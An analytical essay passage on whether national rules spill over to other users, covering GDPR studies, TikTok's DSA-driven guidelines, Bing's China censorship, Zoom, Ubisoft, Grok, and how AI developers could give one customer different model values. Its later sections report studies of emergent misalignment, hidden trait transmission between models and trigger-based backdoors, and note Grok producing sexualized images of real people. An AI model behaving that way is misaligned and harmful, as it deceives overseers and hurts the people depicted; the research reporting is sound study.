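The researchers measured different parts of the product. Peukert and colleagues counted pieces of outside code. Deleting that code removes it for every visitor, unless someone adds a check for the visitor's location. Frankenreiter looked mostly at legal rights, which a company can limit to Europeans with one sentence, and points out that changes to a website's structure or design are harder to limit to Europe. So it is not surprising that more of the change in code reached Americans at first, while the rights mostly stayed in Europe.

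Timing also matters, because the two studies measured different periods. Peukert and colleagues estimated the change immediately after the law took effect, when companies were most uncertain. Yu and colleagues measured tracking long after companies had learned what they could do without being penalized and had tools for adapting to each country. But their study covers a single month, so it can't show whether tracking outside Europe had ever fallen on these sites.

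The studies also differ in the size of the websites they cover. Peukert and colleagues' sample of 110,706 sites consists mostly of little-known ones, which accounted for most of the reduction they found, while the other two studies concentrate on popular sites. For the 599 sites in the sample that were among the world's thousand most popular, the estimated change outside the law's reach was close to zero, though imprecise. A small company has less money for a second version, so this pattern fits the theory better than Frankenreiter's results for privacy policies do. The largest companies may have had political reasons to announce generous policies, and those reasons would not have affected how many trackers they used.

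Developers of widely used AI models resemble the large websites more than the small ones, so the evidence from privacy law suggests that they would often limit a European rule to Europe if they could apply it by location, unless customers elsewhere also wanted it.

### Will the AI Act be different?

The EU's AI Act could have more influence than the GDPR because some of its rules concern how companies build a system, which is harder to vary by location than a consent banner. Peukert and colleagues thought the 2021 draft could contribute to a Brussels effect because it proposed fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover and covered companies outside the EU if people used their systems, or the output of those systems, inside it.

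In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively forecast that parts of the EU's AI Act would change products outside Europe and that other governments would copy parts of it. They thought product changes were most likely at large American technology companies with systems classed as "high-risk" under the Act, such as software for screening job applicants.

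Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution was more doubtful, arguing in *The EU AI Act will have global impact, but a limited Brussels Effect* (2022) that the Act would strongly influence AI built into international online platforms but have little effect on many local or individually tailored systems. The disagreement is largely about customization costs. A company that already adapts its hiring software to each employer can apply the European requirements only to the versions it supplies to employers in Europe. That would be harder for a platform that uses one system to match workers and employers across borders.

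Experience with the GDPR supports Engler's doubts where a rule requires a notice or grants a right. For example, a company could easily tell only Europeans that they are talking to a machine. A rule about training data would be harder to confine to Europe, because the developer would have to train a separate model for Europeans to keep the old one for everyone else. Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast is more plausible for such rules.

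By late 2026 there was little evidence either way. The duties for high-risk systems, on which the forecast mainly depends, did not yet apply. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) describes the Act, along with the GDPR and other European digital laws, as increasingly a "global reference point". ITIF, a think tank that opposes such rules, warns poorer countries against copying them. It mostly objects to governments adopting European-style laws, not to developers changing their products where no such law exists.

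Companies' disclosures are also weak evidence. A developer can mention the AI Act in its published safety policy without changing the model, just as many American sites added the GDPR's language without giving Americans the rights that law provides.

The Act may also affect default values less than other parts of the product. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models mostly concern documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, testing for serious risks. A developer could meet all of them worldwide without changing its model's answers about abortion or immigration.

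Researchers could test for spillover by questioning a model from inside and outside the EU, before and after a particular duty takes effect, and comparing the results with those from models not offered in Europe.

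## Do online platforms apply one country's speech rules to everyone?

A platform's speech rules resemble a model's default values more than the platform's cookie settings do, because speech rules affect what people read about contested subjects. When a government wants a post gone, a platform has two main options. It can geofence the post, hiding it only from users in that country, or remove it under its community standards (also called guidelines or terms of service), which set out what anyone may post.

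Most large platforms have one set of standards for the whole world. Facebook and YouTube, for example, remove material that breaks their own terms globally (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2019). So if a government bans something by law, a platform may hide it only from people in that country, but if the government gets the same ban into the platform's standards, the platform removes it for everyone. For a single post, the spillover ratio is 0 if the platform hides it only in that country and 1 if it removes it worldwide.

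### European pressure before there was a law

After terrorist attacks in late 2015, EU regulators threatened technology companies with very large fines, and possibly criminal penalties, unless they quickly removed extremist and hateful content. The dominant platforms then agreed with the European Commission, the EU's executive, to respond to reports of hate speech within 24 hours. They also planned a shared database of digital fingerprints of banned extremist images, so that when one company removed an image, the others could find and review copies on their own platforms.

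The law professor Danielle Citron argued in *Extremist Speech, Compelled Conformity, and Censorship Creep* (2018) that the platforms had changed their speech policies mainly because of government pressure, not market demand. In a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, she warned that political criticism and newsworthy material could disappear from platforms worldwide as a result.

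A 2018 post on the law blog Balkinization explained why the effect would extend beyond Europe. Lawyers had long disputed whether a country may enforce its speech laws abroad. The European Commission could avoid that dispute by relying partly on the platforms' own terms, which already applied everywhere.

The timing supports Citron's argument, but many Americans also wanted terrorist videos removed, and the platforms might have tightened those rules anyway. The argument is stronger for hate speech, since American law permits much hate speech that European countries forbid.

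### What TikTok's documents show

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), passed in 2022, requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce "systemic risks", including harm to elections and public debate. A company that doesn't comply can be fined up to 6 percent of its worldwide revenue. In Reason's *E.U.'s Digital Services Act Threatens Americans' Free Speech*, the free speech advocate Jacob Mchangama predicted that American companies would find it "tempting and financially wise" to move their global rules toward Europe's.

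The US House Judiciary Committee, which has a Republican majority, subpoenaed technology companies' internal documents to find out whether platforms had applied one country's speech rules to everyone. It published the results in *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025) and *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026). Both reports are openly partisan, so their summaries warrant caution.

For example, the first report says that at a workshop in May 2025 the Commission classified the phrase "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech. The committee's Democratic members replied in *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)* that the phrase came from a longer hypothetical case in which someone posted a picture of a woman in a hijab with the caption "Terrorist in disguise" and repeatedly harassed a 16-year-old girl. The second report's summary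 quotes the Commission as recommending "continuous review of [global] community guidelines". The committee's staff added the word "global", and later in the report they quote the same phrase without it.

The TikTok documents are harder to dismiss. In July 2023, shortly before the DSA became enforceable, TikTok began updating its Community Guidelines, which apply to users everywhere. An internal survey listed the "primary motivation" for the changes as "to achieve compliance with the Digital Services Act". A March 2024 summary, citing the company's legal team, described the updates as "mainly related to compliance" with the DSA.

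TikTok's new rules took effect in 2024. They kept "marginalizing speech", including coded statements that "normalize inequitable treatment", out of the For You feed, where users discover videos. They also covered misinformation that "undermines public trust" and "media presented out of context".

This is better evidence of spillover than almost anything in the textbook dispute, because TikTok privately named the cause. The written guidelines changed in the same way for everyone, so the ratio for them is 1. The practical effect on Americans is unknown. The committee doesn't report how many American videos the rules affected, and a video that TikTok keeps out of the feed can still be on the site. TikTok also had to decide how to satisfy a vague law, and it may have added changes it wanted anyway.

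The committee's evidence about other companies is weaker. Microsoft told the Commission that it had considered changing the terms of its search engine Bing, and the committee concludes only that the company "may have" done so. YouTube reported that its restrictions on videos about firearms and disputed elections were in line with its commitments under an EU code on disinformation. But a company that has to file such reports will list any policy that fits, and YouTube had obvious reasons within the United States to adopt both policies.

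In December 2022, Commission officials asked YouTube, Twitter and TikTok to explain in writing why an American documentary about vaccines was still available. YouTube replied that it had removed the film. If it did so under its own guidelines, the film disappeared worldwide, but the committee doesn't say which rule YouTube applied. American officials were also pressing platforms about the pandemic at the time. Alphabet, which owns YouTube, later told the committee that the Biden administration had pressured it to remove content. American pressure may therefore have caused some of the changes that the committee blames on Europe.

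X, formerly Twitter, resisted more openly. It left the disinformation code in May 2023. In August 2024 a European commissioner, Thierry Breton, warned its owner, Elon Musk, that "spillovers" into the EU from a live interview with Donald Trump could lead to measures under the DSA. X broadcast the interview anyway. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, though the fine was for misleading verification badges, poor advertising transparency and restricting researchers' access to data.

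### Whose choice was it?

Thomas (2026) reported in *Is the EU really censoring Americans, interfering in elections* that a Commission spokesman called the second report's claims "completely unfounded". The spokesman pointed out that Meta had reversed almost 30 percent of its 24.5 million moderation decisions in the EU in the first half of 2025, and credited the DSA. These reversals don't explain why TikTok changed its guidelines, though they may well be good for Europeans' free speech. The European Policy Centre's *The US GOP’s disinformation on Europe’s Digital Rules* (2025) had dismissed the first report as a political tactic.

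Claes de Vreese, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, told Thomas that platforms had in the past adopted EU regulations as their global rules, "but this is their choice". The House Democrats likewise argued that a company could apply a moderation decision in Finland without affecting users in the United States or Japan.

These replies are about who deserves the blame. If TikTok changed its rules for everyone because of a European law, that is spillover, whether or not TikTok could have written separate rules for Europe. De Vreese accepts that such changes have happened.

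Platforms could vary their speech rules by country more easily than the committee suggests. The committee argues that they had no real alternative to a single set of rules because they would need to know where every user is, and users could get around local rules with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be somewhere else. But many websites already vary their privacy settings by country, and the committee's own documents include a guide that TikTok wrote for moderating Slovakia's 2023 election. Location-based rules can also work for most people even if some evade them.

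Some courts, though, have found it insufficient to block a post only in their own country. According to the House Judiciary Committee, German courts interpreted a 2017 law as requiring worldwide removal, because Germans with a VPN could still see a geofenced post. Under such a ruling, a platform can't comply by making a separate version for that country, however little it would cost. It has to remove the post for everyone, defy the court or leave the country.

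The committee's third argument, about cost, is better. Hiding one post from one country is cheap once a platform has the software. But to restrict "coded statements" only in Europe, TikTok would need its moderators and software to judge videos by two standards, and it would have to keep both standards up to date. A platform is therefore more likely to apply a vague rule globally than a specific order, and the DSA's rules on systemic risk are very vague.

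Moderation statistics don't show whether platforms apply one country's speech rules to everyone. *Automated Transparency* (2024) examined the EU database in which platforms record their decisions and found that about 73 percent of the restrictions covered the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighboring countries) and 16 percent covered the EU alone. A record that a post was restricted throughout Europe doesn't show that Americans could still see it, so these figures don't establish that geofencing is widespread.

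The House Democrats cite Commission figures indicating that platforms make more than 99 percent of moderation decisions on their own initiative to enforce their own terms, and that official orders account for less than 0.001 percent of removals. If Citron is right, we should expect figures like these. If TikTok restricted 1,000 videos under a rule it adopted because of the DSA, all 1,000 would count as TikTok's own decisions.

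### Chinese censorship in American searches

Facebook and Twitter don't comply with China's speech rules, and China blocks them. ByteDance runs separate apps, Douyin in China and TikTok elsewhere. Microsoft has offered a censored version of Bing in China since 2009, but that censorship has sometimes appeared in other versions of Bing.

In December 2021, researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab tested Bing's autosuggestions, the possible searches that appear as someone types (*Bada Bing, Bada Boom*, 2022). They collected the names of people whose Wikipedia articles had at least 1,000 views in a month, 7,186 in Chinese characters and 97,698 in English letters. They entered each name without its last letter, in full, and followed by a space. If Bing never suggested a name, even though Bing's data showed at least 35 searches for it over six months in the region being tested, they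 counted the name as censored.

When set to the United States and English, Bing censored 32 of the names in Chinese characters. Of these, 30 belonged to people who are politically sensitive in China, mostly Communist Party leaders. Only 11 of 120 randomly chosen uncensored names belonged to politically sensitive people, a difference far too large to be chance.

The results for names in English letters were less clear. Bing censored 641 of them, but most belonged to people associated with pornography or erotic entertainment, and a crude filter had apparently caught others, such as the actor Dick Van Dyke. Only 11 were politically sensitive in China, among them "Xi Jinping" and "Tank Man", the unidentified protester who stood in front of tanks in Beijing in 1989. That was not significantly more than chance would produce. But when the researchers then looked only at Chinese names in the standard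 Latin spelling, all eight censored names were politically sensitive, compared with 18 of 120 uncensored ones.

They also tried every date in the year. In the American version, "june fourth", the date of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, was the only one for which Bing sometimes offered no suggestions. The same was true of the international edition of Bing's Chinese version, but not of the Canadian version.

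The problem also affected the Windows Start menu's search box and DuckDuckGo, a search engine that uses Bing's data. It lasted from at least October 2021 to May 2022, though the censored names varied.

Microsoft told Vice that the cause was a technical error, which it had addressed. It had earlier blamed "accidental human error" when Bing showed no images for "tank man" in the United States in 2021. In 2009 it blamed a bug when image searches in simplified Chinese produced results favorable to the Chinese government, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Claims It Fixed Bing’s Chinese Search ‘Bug’* (2009).

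Three accidents that all favor the same government look suspicious, but some of Citizen Lab's findings support Microsoft's explanation. The censored names changed over time and differed between the United States and Canada, which would be strange for a deliberate policy. The American suggestions were also unusually similar to the Chinese version's, so the two probably shared data or software. Shared data on searches in China can't be the whole explanation, because people there have no reason to avoid searching for Xi Jinping, so some of the filtering itself probably carried over to the American version.

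If so, Microsoft had already paid for a separate version, and its other customers still received some of the censorship. The worked example of the seller and its large buyer didn't allow for this. If a seller separates two versions poorly, restrictions meant for one can reach users of the other without anyone deciding to change the common product.

### Meetings and a video game

Zoom, an American company that provides video meetings, did make a decision. Zoom's *Improving Our Policies as We Continue to Enable Global Collaboration* (2020) gives the company's account. In May 2020 the Chinese government told Zoom that online commemorations of the Tiananmen massacre were illegal in China, and demanded that it end the meetings and close the hosts' accounts. Zoom had no means of removing participants by country. It ended three of the four meetings that it identified, at least in part, and suspended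 or terminated five hosts' accounts, one in Hong Kong and four in the United States. (Fortune (2020) reported three accounts at the time, and Zoom revised its own account that December.)

Zoom did not comply with every Chinese demand. One of the commemorations had three sessions, and despite a demand to act, the company did not interfere with a later session because nobody from mainland China was taking part. It also admitted that it "could have kept the meetings running", though with "significant repercussions".

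After press reports about the suspensions, Zoom restored the accounts and promised that Chinese requests would no longer affect anyone outside the mainland. It also said it would develop "over the next several days" a way to block participants by country. If this took only days, customizing the product by country required little work, and Zoom hadn't expected to need the tool. The change protected people elsewhere, but also made it easier for Zoom to exclude people in China from meetings.

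In November 2018 the French video game company Ubisoft announced that it would remove blood, skulls, slot machines and some sexual imagery from *Tom Clancy's Rainbow Six Siege*, an online shooting game, to prepare for selling it in more Asian countries. It planned to make the changes worldwide because, it said, a single version would spare its developers from duplicating work. Players in other countries protested and posted negative reviews, and before the end of the month Ubisoft promised to reverse the changes.

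Ubisoft had in effect cited the customization cost F as the reason for its decision. It probably underestimated k, the share of spending its other customers would withdraw. Many players may have cared less about the slot machines than about Ubisoft trying to please censors elsewhere by changing a game they had already bought.

### Grok's images

In January 2026, a dispute over Grok, the chatbot built into X, led to both a global restriction and one limited to certain locations. Users had been asking Grok to turn photographs of real people, mostly women, into sexualized images. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot, and authorities in Britain and California opened investigations.

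X responded in the middle of the month by announcing that Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user. But it blocked the generation of images of real people in bikinis or underwear only in places where such images were illegal. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards could still obtain some sexualized images of real people, so the announcement did not reliably describe what users could do.

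The global restriction is a doubtful example of spillover. No single buyer was dominant, some of the pressure came from California, in X's home country, and many users objected to the images themselves. The geofenced restriction is more informative because it shows that an AI developer can vary what a model will produce by location, at least when the developer can state the rule fairly precisely.

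An EU ban on "nudification" apps, which use AI to make sexualized images of people without their consent, began to apply on December 2, 2026. It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban came too late to explain X's restrictions in January. It was not yet clear whether developers would apply it only in Europe.

### When global changes last

| Case | Source of the demand | What reached people elsewhere | How long it lasted |
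| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TikTok's guidelines | EU | Limits on "marginalizing speech" and some misinformation | From 2024, with no reversal reported by February 2026 |
| Bing's suggestions | China | Missing names in the United States and Canada | At least October 2021 to May 2022 |
| Zoom's meetings | China | Interrupted meetings and five closed accounts | A few weeks at most for the best-known accounts |
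| *Rainbow Six Siege* | Expected rules in Asian countries | Planned removal of blood, gambling and sexual imagery | Withdrawn within the month |
| Grok's image editing | Several governments | A ban on editing real people into revealing clothing | From January 2026 |

TikTok changed its rules as a matter of policy, Bing's censorship was probably an error, and Zoom and Ubisoft applied their changes to everyone because they had no separate version ready. Publicity worked fastest against Zoom and Ubisoft, where the people affected knew exactly what they had lost and the companies could restore it without necessarily giving up the Asian market.

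TikTok would find it harder to reverse its changes, because it would need a second set of rules for some very vague categories and would have to convince the Commission that Europeans were still protected. It is also under less pressure from its other users, since an American can't easily tell that a video is missing from the For You feed.

Publicity may have prompted Microsoft to correct particular faults in Bing, but it did not prevent new ones. As long as the Chinese and American versions share data or software, similar faults can happen again, and someone outside the company has to notice them.

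These cases probably make publicity look more effective than it is, because a change that nobody discovers can't appear in the table. Zoom's hosts knew at once that their meetings had ended. But it took a test of more than 100,000 names to establish what Bing was leaving out, and a congressional subpoena to reveal why TikTok had rewritten its guidelines.

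## Can an AI developer give one customer different values without changing the shared model?

To keep its European rules in Europe, TikTok would have had to judge videos by two standards. An AI developer can often give customers models with different values with much less work, because it can set those values in several places, some of which cost almost nothing to change. From cheapest to most expensive, they are the system prompt, a filter on the model's output, a fine-tuned variant of the finished model, a separate round of post-training, and a separate model trained from scratch.

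The customization cost F depends on which of these a demand requires. In the earlier example, where F was $5 million, the seller made a separate version once k passed 5.6 percent. If F were $50,000, that threshold would be less than 0.06 percent. A demanded change would then reach other customers only if almost none of them minded it.

### Many viewpoints, one default

A publisher that wanted to give Texas and California different accounts of a subject had to print two textbooks. A language model learns many accounts from its training text, so the same model can argue for a higher minimum wage in one conversation and against it in the next. A customer who wants a particular perspective can often get it by asking, and OpenAI's rules allow this as long as the request is explicit.

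Someone who doesn't ask for different values still gets a single answer. That answer may present two sides of a question, but the developer has influenced which two sides appear and whether the model treats the question as open.

These defaults can be very stable. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) asked Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, nine political questions, such as how much it supported gay marriage or the Republican Party on a scale from 0 to 9. For eight of them, the model put more than 95 percent of the probability on one number.

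A dominant buyer only needs to change the model's default viewpoint, and the developer may be able to do that for one customer alone. Other viewpoints can stay in the model, whereas Texas could get a topic removed from a textbook altogether.

### Instructions and filters

A system prompt is the easiest way to give the model different values for one customer. The developer or the customer only has to write a few paragraphs of instructions, and the model stays the same for everyone else.

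The model may not follow the customer's instructions, however. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers that made claims about such instructions. Some reported that stating values explicitly reduced unsafe answers. Others reported that models follow values from their training, such as helpfulness, more reliably than values a customer writes down, or that models remained unsafe for certain uses despite clear instructions. People who write system prompts also rely heavily on trial and error. Both an American order on government purchases of AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treat system prompts as something officials can inspect, but a prompt that states acceptable values doesn't guarantee that the model's answers will reflect them.

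One advantage of system prompts over training is that their effects seem to stay closer to the intended subject. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) put five examples of politically slanted economics answers into the system prompt of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The model's answers to other economics questions shifted nearly as far as when the researchers trained it on a full set of such answers. The right-leaning examples had little effect on most other subjects.

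The developer's hard rules still apply. A government agency could use a system prompt to ask for a free-market perspective on trade, but not to remove a refusal those rules require.

A filter is a separate program that checks users' requests or the model's answers and blocks some of them. It can enforce a ban even when the model would have answered. A developer can switch it on for one customer or one country, as X did with some of Grok's images. But a filter can only withhold an answer, so it can't make a one-sided answer balanced.

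A filter is easy to write and test when the customer can list what it wants blocked, such as particular names. Even then, it can block harmless text, as Bing's filter did with Dick Van Dyke's name. A ban on insulting the head of state is harder to enforce because the filter has to detect insults by their meaning, in every language the customer's users speak. The developer must then decide how many harmless answers it is willing to block.

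A filter is meant to change only one customer's product, but the Bing case suggests that it can reach other users if two versions share software. A label would make such mistakes easier to notice. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), OpenAI promises that when ChatGPT omits something for legal reasons, it will say what kind of information is missing and why. An American who saw a notice about Emirati law would know that the filter had been applied by mistake.

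None of this works for a developer that lets people download its model, as several Chinese companies do. Whoever runs the model controls the prompt and the filter, so the developer can only give customers different values by training different models.

### Three ways to train a separate version

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on examples of the answers a customer wants. The developer keeps the original and gives the customer an altered copy. Graham and colleagues used only 50 to 200 examples in each of their main experiments, and had another AI model write most of them.

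The developer can make a more thorough change by taking the model as it was before post-training and redoing that stage with different goals. This can change what the model refuses and which questions it treats as contested. It also costs far more, because someone has to decide how the new version should behave in thousands of situations, produce the training material, and check the results.

The customer can do some of the work of customizing the model. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, describe how a government could license a company's base model and do the post-training itself in a secure environment. The government avoids the risk and expense of pretraining, and the developer doesn't have to pay for the separate version. A large agency with its own engineers could therefore get a model with quite different values at little cost to the seller.

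Training a separate base model is the most expensive option and the only one that changes what the model originally learned. Lu and colleagues warn that training from scratch can be prohibitively expensive, though it gives a government control over the system's values and knowledge. Their examples include Switzerland, which backed Apertus, and the United Arab Emirates, which backed Falcon. I doubt a commercial developer would build a second base model just to satisfy one customer's views. If a demand required one, the developer would have to change the shared model for everyone or refuse.

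Even full post-training doesn't make a model follow its rules every time. Guo and Wolfe, two OpenAI researchers, tested six of the company's models against its Model Spec (*Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026). GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of cases, and the best model, GPT-5 Thinking, in 89 percent. Part of the difference is due to changes in the Spec after OpenAI trained the older models. A variant for one government would receive less attention than these flagship products and would probably not comply more often.

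### Narrow training can have broad effects

Fine-tuning a model to meet a customer's few specific demands can also change its answers on subjects that the training examples don't cover.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe experiments they first released in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on similar tasks. It also began to praise Nazi ideology, give harmful advice and assert that AI should enslave humans in reply to ordinary questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of such questions, it gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, up from 0 percent before the training. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 percent.

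The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment. It did not appear when they trained models on secure code, or on the same insecure code in examples where the user explicitly asked for it, such as for teaching. They therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the examples matters as well as their content. Other researchers have since produced the effect, at rates of up to 40 percent, with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

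No government is likely to order insecure code, so the experiments by Graham and colleagues are more relevant. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on right-leaning answers to 200 economics questions. These answers were factually defensible and written in dry academic prose. The researchers also fine-tuned a second version on left-leaning answers to the same questions. Another model then used a political scale from 0 to 1 to score both versions' answers on subjects outside economics, such as criminal justice and the environment. On average, the first version had moved 0.19 to the right and the second 0.17 to the left.

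A customer could cause such a shift by accident. Fifty answers to workplace questions, written in the style of a human resources consultant, moved the model 0.15 to the left on other subjects. Even economics answers that the researchers had designed to be balanced moved it somewhat to the right.

Other measurements suggest smaller effects. On an existing set of opinion survey questions, the model's partisan score was 0.05 before training, 0.01 after the right-leaning examples and 0.07 after the left-leaning ones. Google's open-weight Gemma 3 also shifted less than GPT-4.1. But the pattern across subjects remained when models from three other families did the scoring.

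Adding an equal amount of ordinary training data only partly reduced the shifts. The left-leaning version still shifted in all ten subject areas, by about half as much as before, and the right-leaning version still shifted clearly in two.

It can be hard to guess which way fine-tuning will shift a model's answers. Terry fine-tuned Qwen on about 100 answers naming a favorite sports team, using teams from the American South for one version and from coastal states for another. He expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both versions gave noticeably different political answers from the original, but their answers resembled each other's and had no clear partisan direction. Some of the change may just be confusion, since the altered models often gave incoherent reasons for their ratings.

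Developers may get better at predicting these effects. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment after narrow training is broad but uneven, and that a model's internal activity before that training could help predict which questions the misalignment would affect.

Other customers have little reason to worry as long as the fine-tuned model remains a separate copy, because the original doesn't change. The customer who ordered the variant is the one who gets more than it asked for. If the developer instead trains the same demand into the shared model, everyone's answers may shift on subjects that the buyer never mentioned. A publisher could replace "millions of years" in a passage on glaciers without affecting the chapter on the Civil War, but an AI developer can't be sure of that. (A few hundred examples would probably have less effect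 as one part of a full round of post-training than they do alone.)

### How one version can influence another

A separate copy made for one government could also affect the next model for everyone, because developers increasingly use existing models to write training material for new ones.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that traits can pass from one model to another through material that seems unrelated to them. They instructed a small version of GPT-4.1 to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. Then they trained a second copy of the original model on those numbers alone. The second copy named the owl as its favorite animal 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards.

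The same thing happened with misalignment. The researchers took a model that had learned to write insecure code and had it solve school mathematics problems. They removed every wrong answer and every sign of misalignment, then trained a normal model on the rest. About 8 percent of that model's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1 percent for the control models. So filtering the data for objectionable content would not be enough to keep a customer's values out of the shared model.

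The effect appeared only between models that had started from the same base model or from closely matched ones, but a developer's variants usually share a base model with its main product. In a commercial product, though, the variant's output would be a small part of a much larger training mixture, which should weaken the effect. The developer can also avoid the problem fairly easily by never using a customer's variant to generate training data for anyone else.

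A developer could try to keep two sets of values in one model. Betley and colleagues trained models that behaved badly only when the user's message contained a particular trigger. A developer could similarly train the shared model to apply a government's values only when a message contained that government's code. The developer would not need to run a second model, but every customer would be using a model altered by the special training, and some of the altered behavior might appear without the code.

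### One rulebook for every version

A company can also limit how far it will customize its own models. OpenAI says its Model Spec applies everywhere it deploys its models, and that localizing ChatGPT may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". The Spec's "red-line principles", which Mowshowitz found unchanged in the October 2026 version, include a promise never to use system messages to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity.

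If OpenAI keeps its promise, a government can't get a slanted ChatGPT by the easiest method. People in that country benefit, but the effect on everyone else is less obvious. If a dominant buyer insists on a change that the rules forbid, OpenAI can refuse, make an exception, or rewrite the rules for all its users. A platform with one set of community standards for the whole world is in a similar position.

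Most demands won't lead to that choice, because the strictest promises cover products OpenAI offers directly to consumers. A ministry that builds its own chatbot on OpenAI's model can write its own system prompt and ask the model to take a particular perspective, as any business can.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has left itself more room for exceptions. Its January 2026 constitution, which describes the character and values it wants Claude to have, covers the company's mainline, general-access models. Anthropic acknowledged when it published the document that some models it trains for specialized uses do not fully fit it. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. A developer can easily write an exception to a rule for one customer, but the results on narrow training suggest that a change to a model's character may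 be harder to contain.

### The cost of testing each version

Because narrow training can change answers on any subject, a developer that fine-tunes a variant has to test much more than the subject the customer asked about. Even Guo and Wolfe's fairly light test of one rulebook, the Spec, used 596 prompts to cover 225 points. A researcher reviewed every prompt and every description of a good answer, and an automated grader scored each response five times.

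Running this test on ten national variants would require 29,800 gradings, which a computer can do cheaply. Deciding what counts as a good answer is more expensive. If the Emirati version should answer some questions differently, someone who knows Emirati law and Arabic has to write new standards for those questions. Whenever the developer replaces the underlying model, it has to repeat the work or leave the customer with an old one.

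A test of this size would also miss small or narrow changes. If the shared model complies 87 percent of the time, a variant's overall score would have to differ by about 4 percentage points before we could confidently rule out chance, assuming the two sets of answers are independent. The test has fewer than three prompts for each point in the Spec, so a change on one subject could easily go unnoticed. Guo and Wolfe call their test a "low-resolution view" and recommend comparing models section by section rather than trusting the absolute scores.

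Testing and maintenance therefore probably make up most of F for a trained variant, while the training can be cheap. A developer could cut the cost by testing less, but it would then know less about how the variant behaves.

### What developers offer in practice

OpenAI's early national versions focused mainly on language. When it opened its Japanese office, OpenAI announced a version of GPT-4 that handled Japanese text better and ran up to three times faster than GPT-4 Turbo. Nothing in the announcement suggested that the model's values differed.

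In May 2025 the company started OpenAI for Countries, aiming for 10 projects with individual countries or regions in the first phase. *Axios' OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI (2025)* described how far OpenAI would customize ChatGPT as one of the big questions about the program. OpenAI answered in February 2026 by publishing the localization rules described above. The first pilot was a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum. Publishers did something similar when they adapted a national textbook to a state's standards.

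A project in the United Arab Emirates sounds more political. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026) relays a report by the news site Semafor that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, on a version of ChatGPT that would speak the local dialect and follow Emirati content restrictions. One person involved told Semafor that a key goal was for the chatbot to "project a political line consistent with the monarchy's".

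ChatGPT probably could not do that without changing the balance of facts, which OpenAI's rules forbid. The rules might not apply if G42, not OpenAI, offered the product, or the person may have described what the Emirati side wanted rather than what OpenAI had agreed to.

eWeek reports that OpenAI planned to create a separate version for the United Arab Emirates by post-training its existing model. It would continue to offer the standard ChatGPT there, changing it only where the law restricts content. If OpenAI kept to that plan, the spillover ratio would be zero, even for users in the Emirates who chose the standard version.

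Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models for American national security agencies in June 2025. Among other differences, they refused less often than its ordinary models when working with classified material. This changes a default value, but few other customers would notice, since they have no classified documents.

In 2025, Google also launched Gemini for Government, and xAI launched Grok for Government. The separate names are weak evidence that these products have different values from the standard versions, because a government edition may differ only in its security, price or connections to other software.

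### Which demands are cheap to confine?

The table lists some possible demands, starting with those that are easiest to satisfy for one customer alone.

| Demand | Cheapest method likely to work | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A local dialect, tone or curriculum | System prompt | Quality in less common languages |
| A particular perspective on a named subject | System prompt | The model may not follow it every time |
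| Silence about listed people or events | Filter | Users find other wordings, and the filter blocks harmless answers |
| Fewer refusals in specialized work | Fine-tuning or separate post-training | Behavior may change in other areas |
| A different outlook across all political subjects | Separate post-training | Someone has to define the outlook and test it everywhere |
| No trace of certain material in what the model learned | Separate base model | Too expensive for most single customers |
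| A commitment about how the company builds all its models | None | A separate version can't satisfy it |

A developer can probably confine the first three demands to one customer for much less than a publisher would spend on a separate edition. These changes are unlikely to reach other customers if those customers would mind them at all. Confining the middle two takes a serious investment, which a large contract could justify. For the last two, the developer must either change the product for everyone or refuse.

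The precision of a government's demand matters as well as its subject. A developer can check whether a filter catches every name on a list of forbidden names, but it can't easily tell whether a few lines of instructions will satisfy a government that wants a model to be "neutral" or to "respect national values". A cautious company might then change its post-training instead, and after paying for that, it may prefer to sell the new model to everyone rather than maintain two versions.

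## Who are the largest buyers of AI models, and what have they demanded?

A developer would retrain a model only for a customer whose business justified the expense. Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing in late 2026 contain unusually detailed figures on how much individual customers matter to an AI company.

Two customers each provided about $550 million, or 12 percent, of Anthropic's revenue of almost $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026). The company did not name them. Some investors had guessed that its two largest customers were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, tools that help programmers write code. Each customer's share of Anthropic's revenue was larger than Texas's share of the national schoolbook market in 1982.

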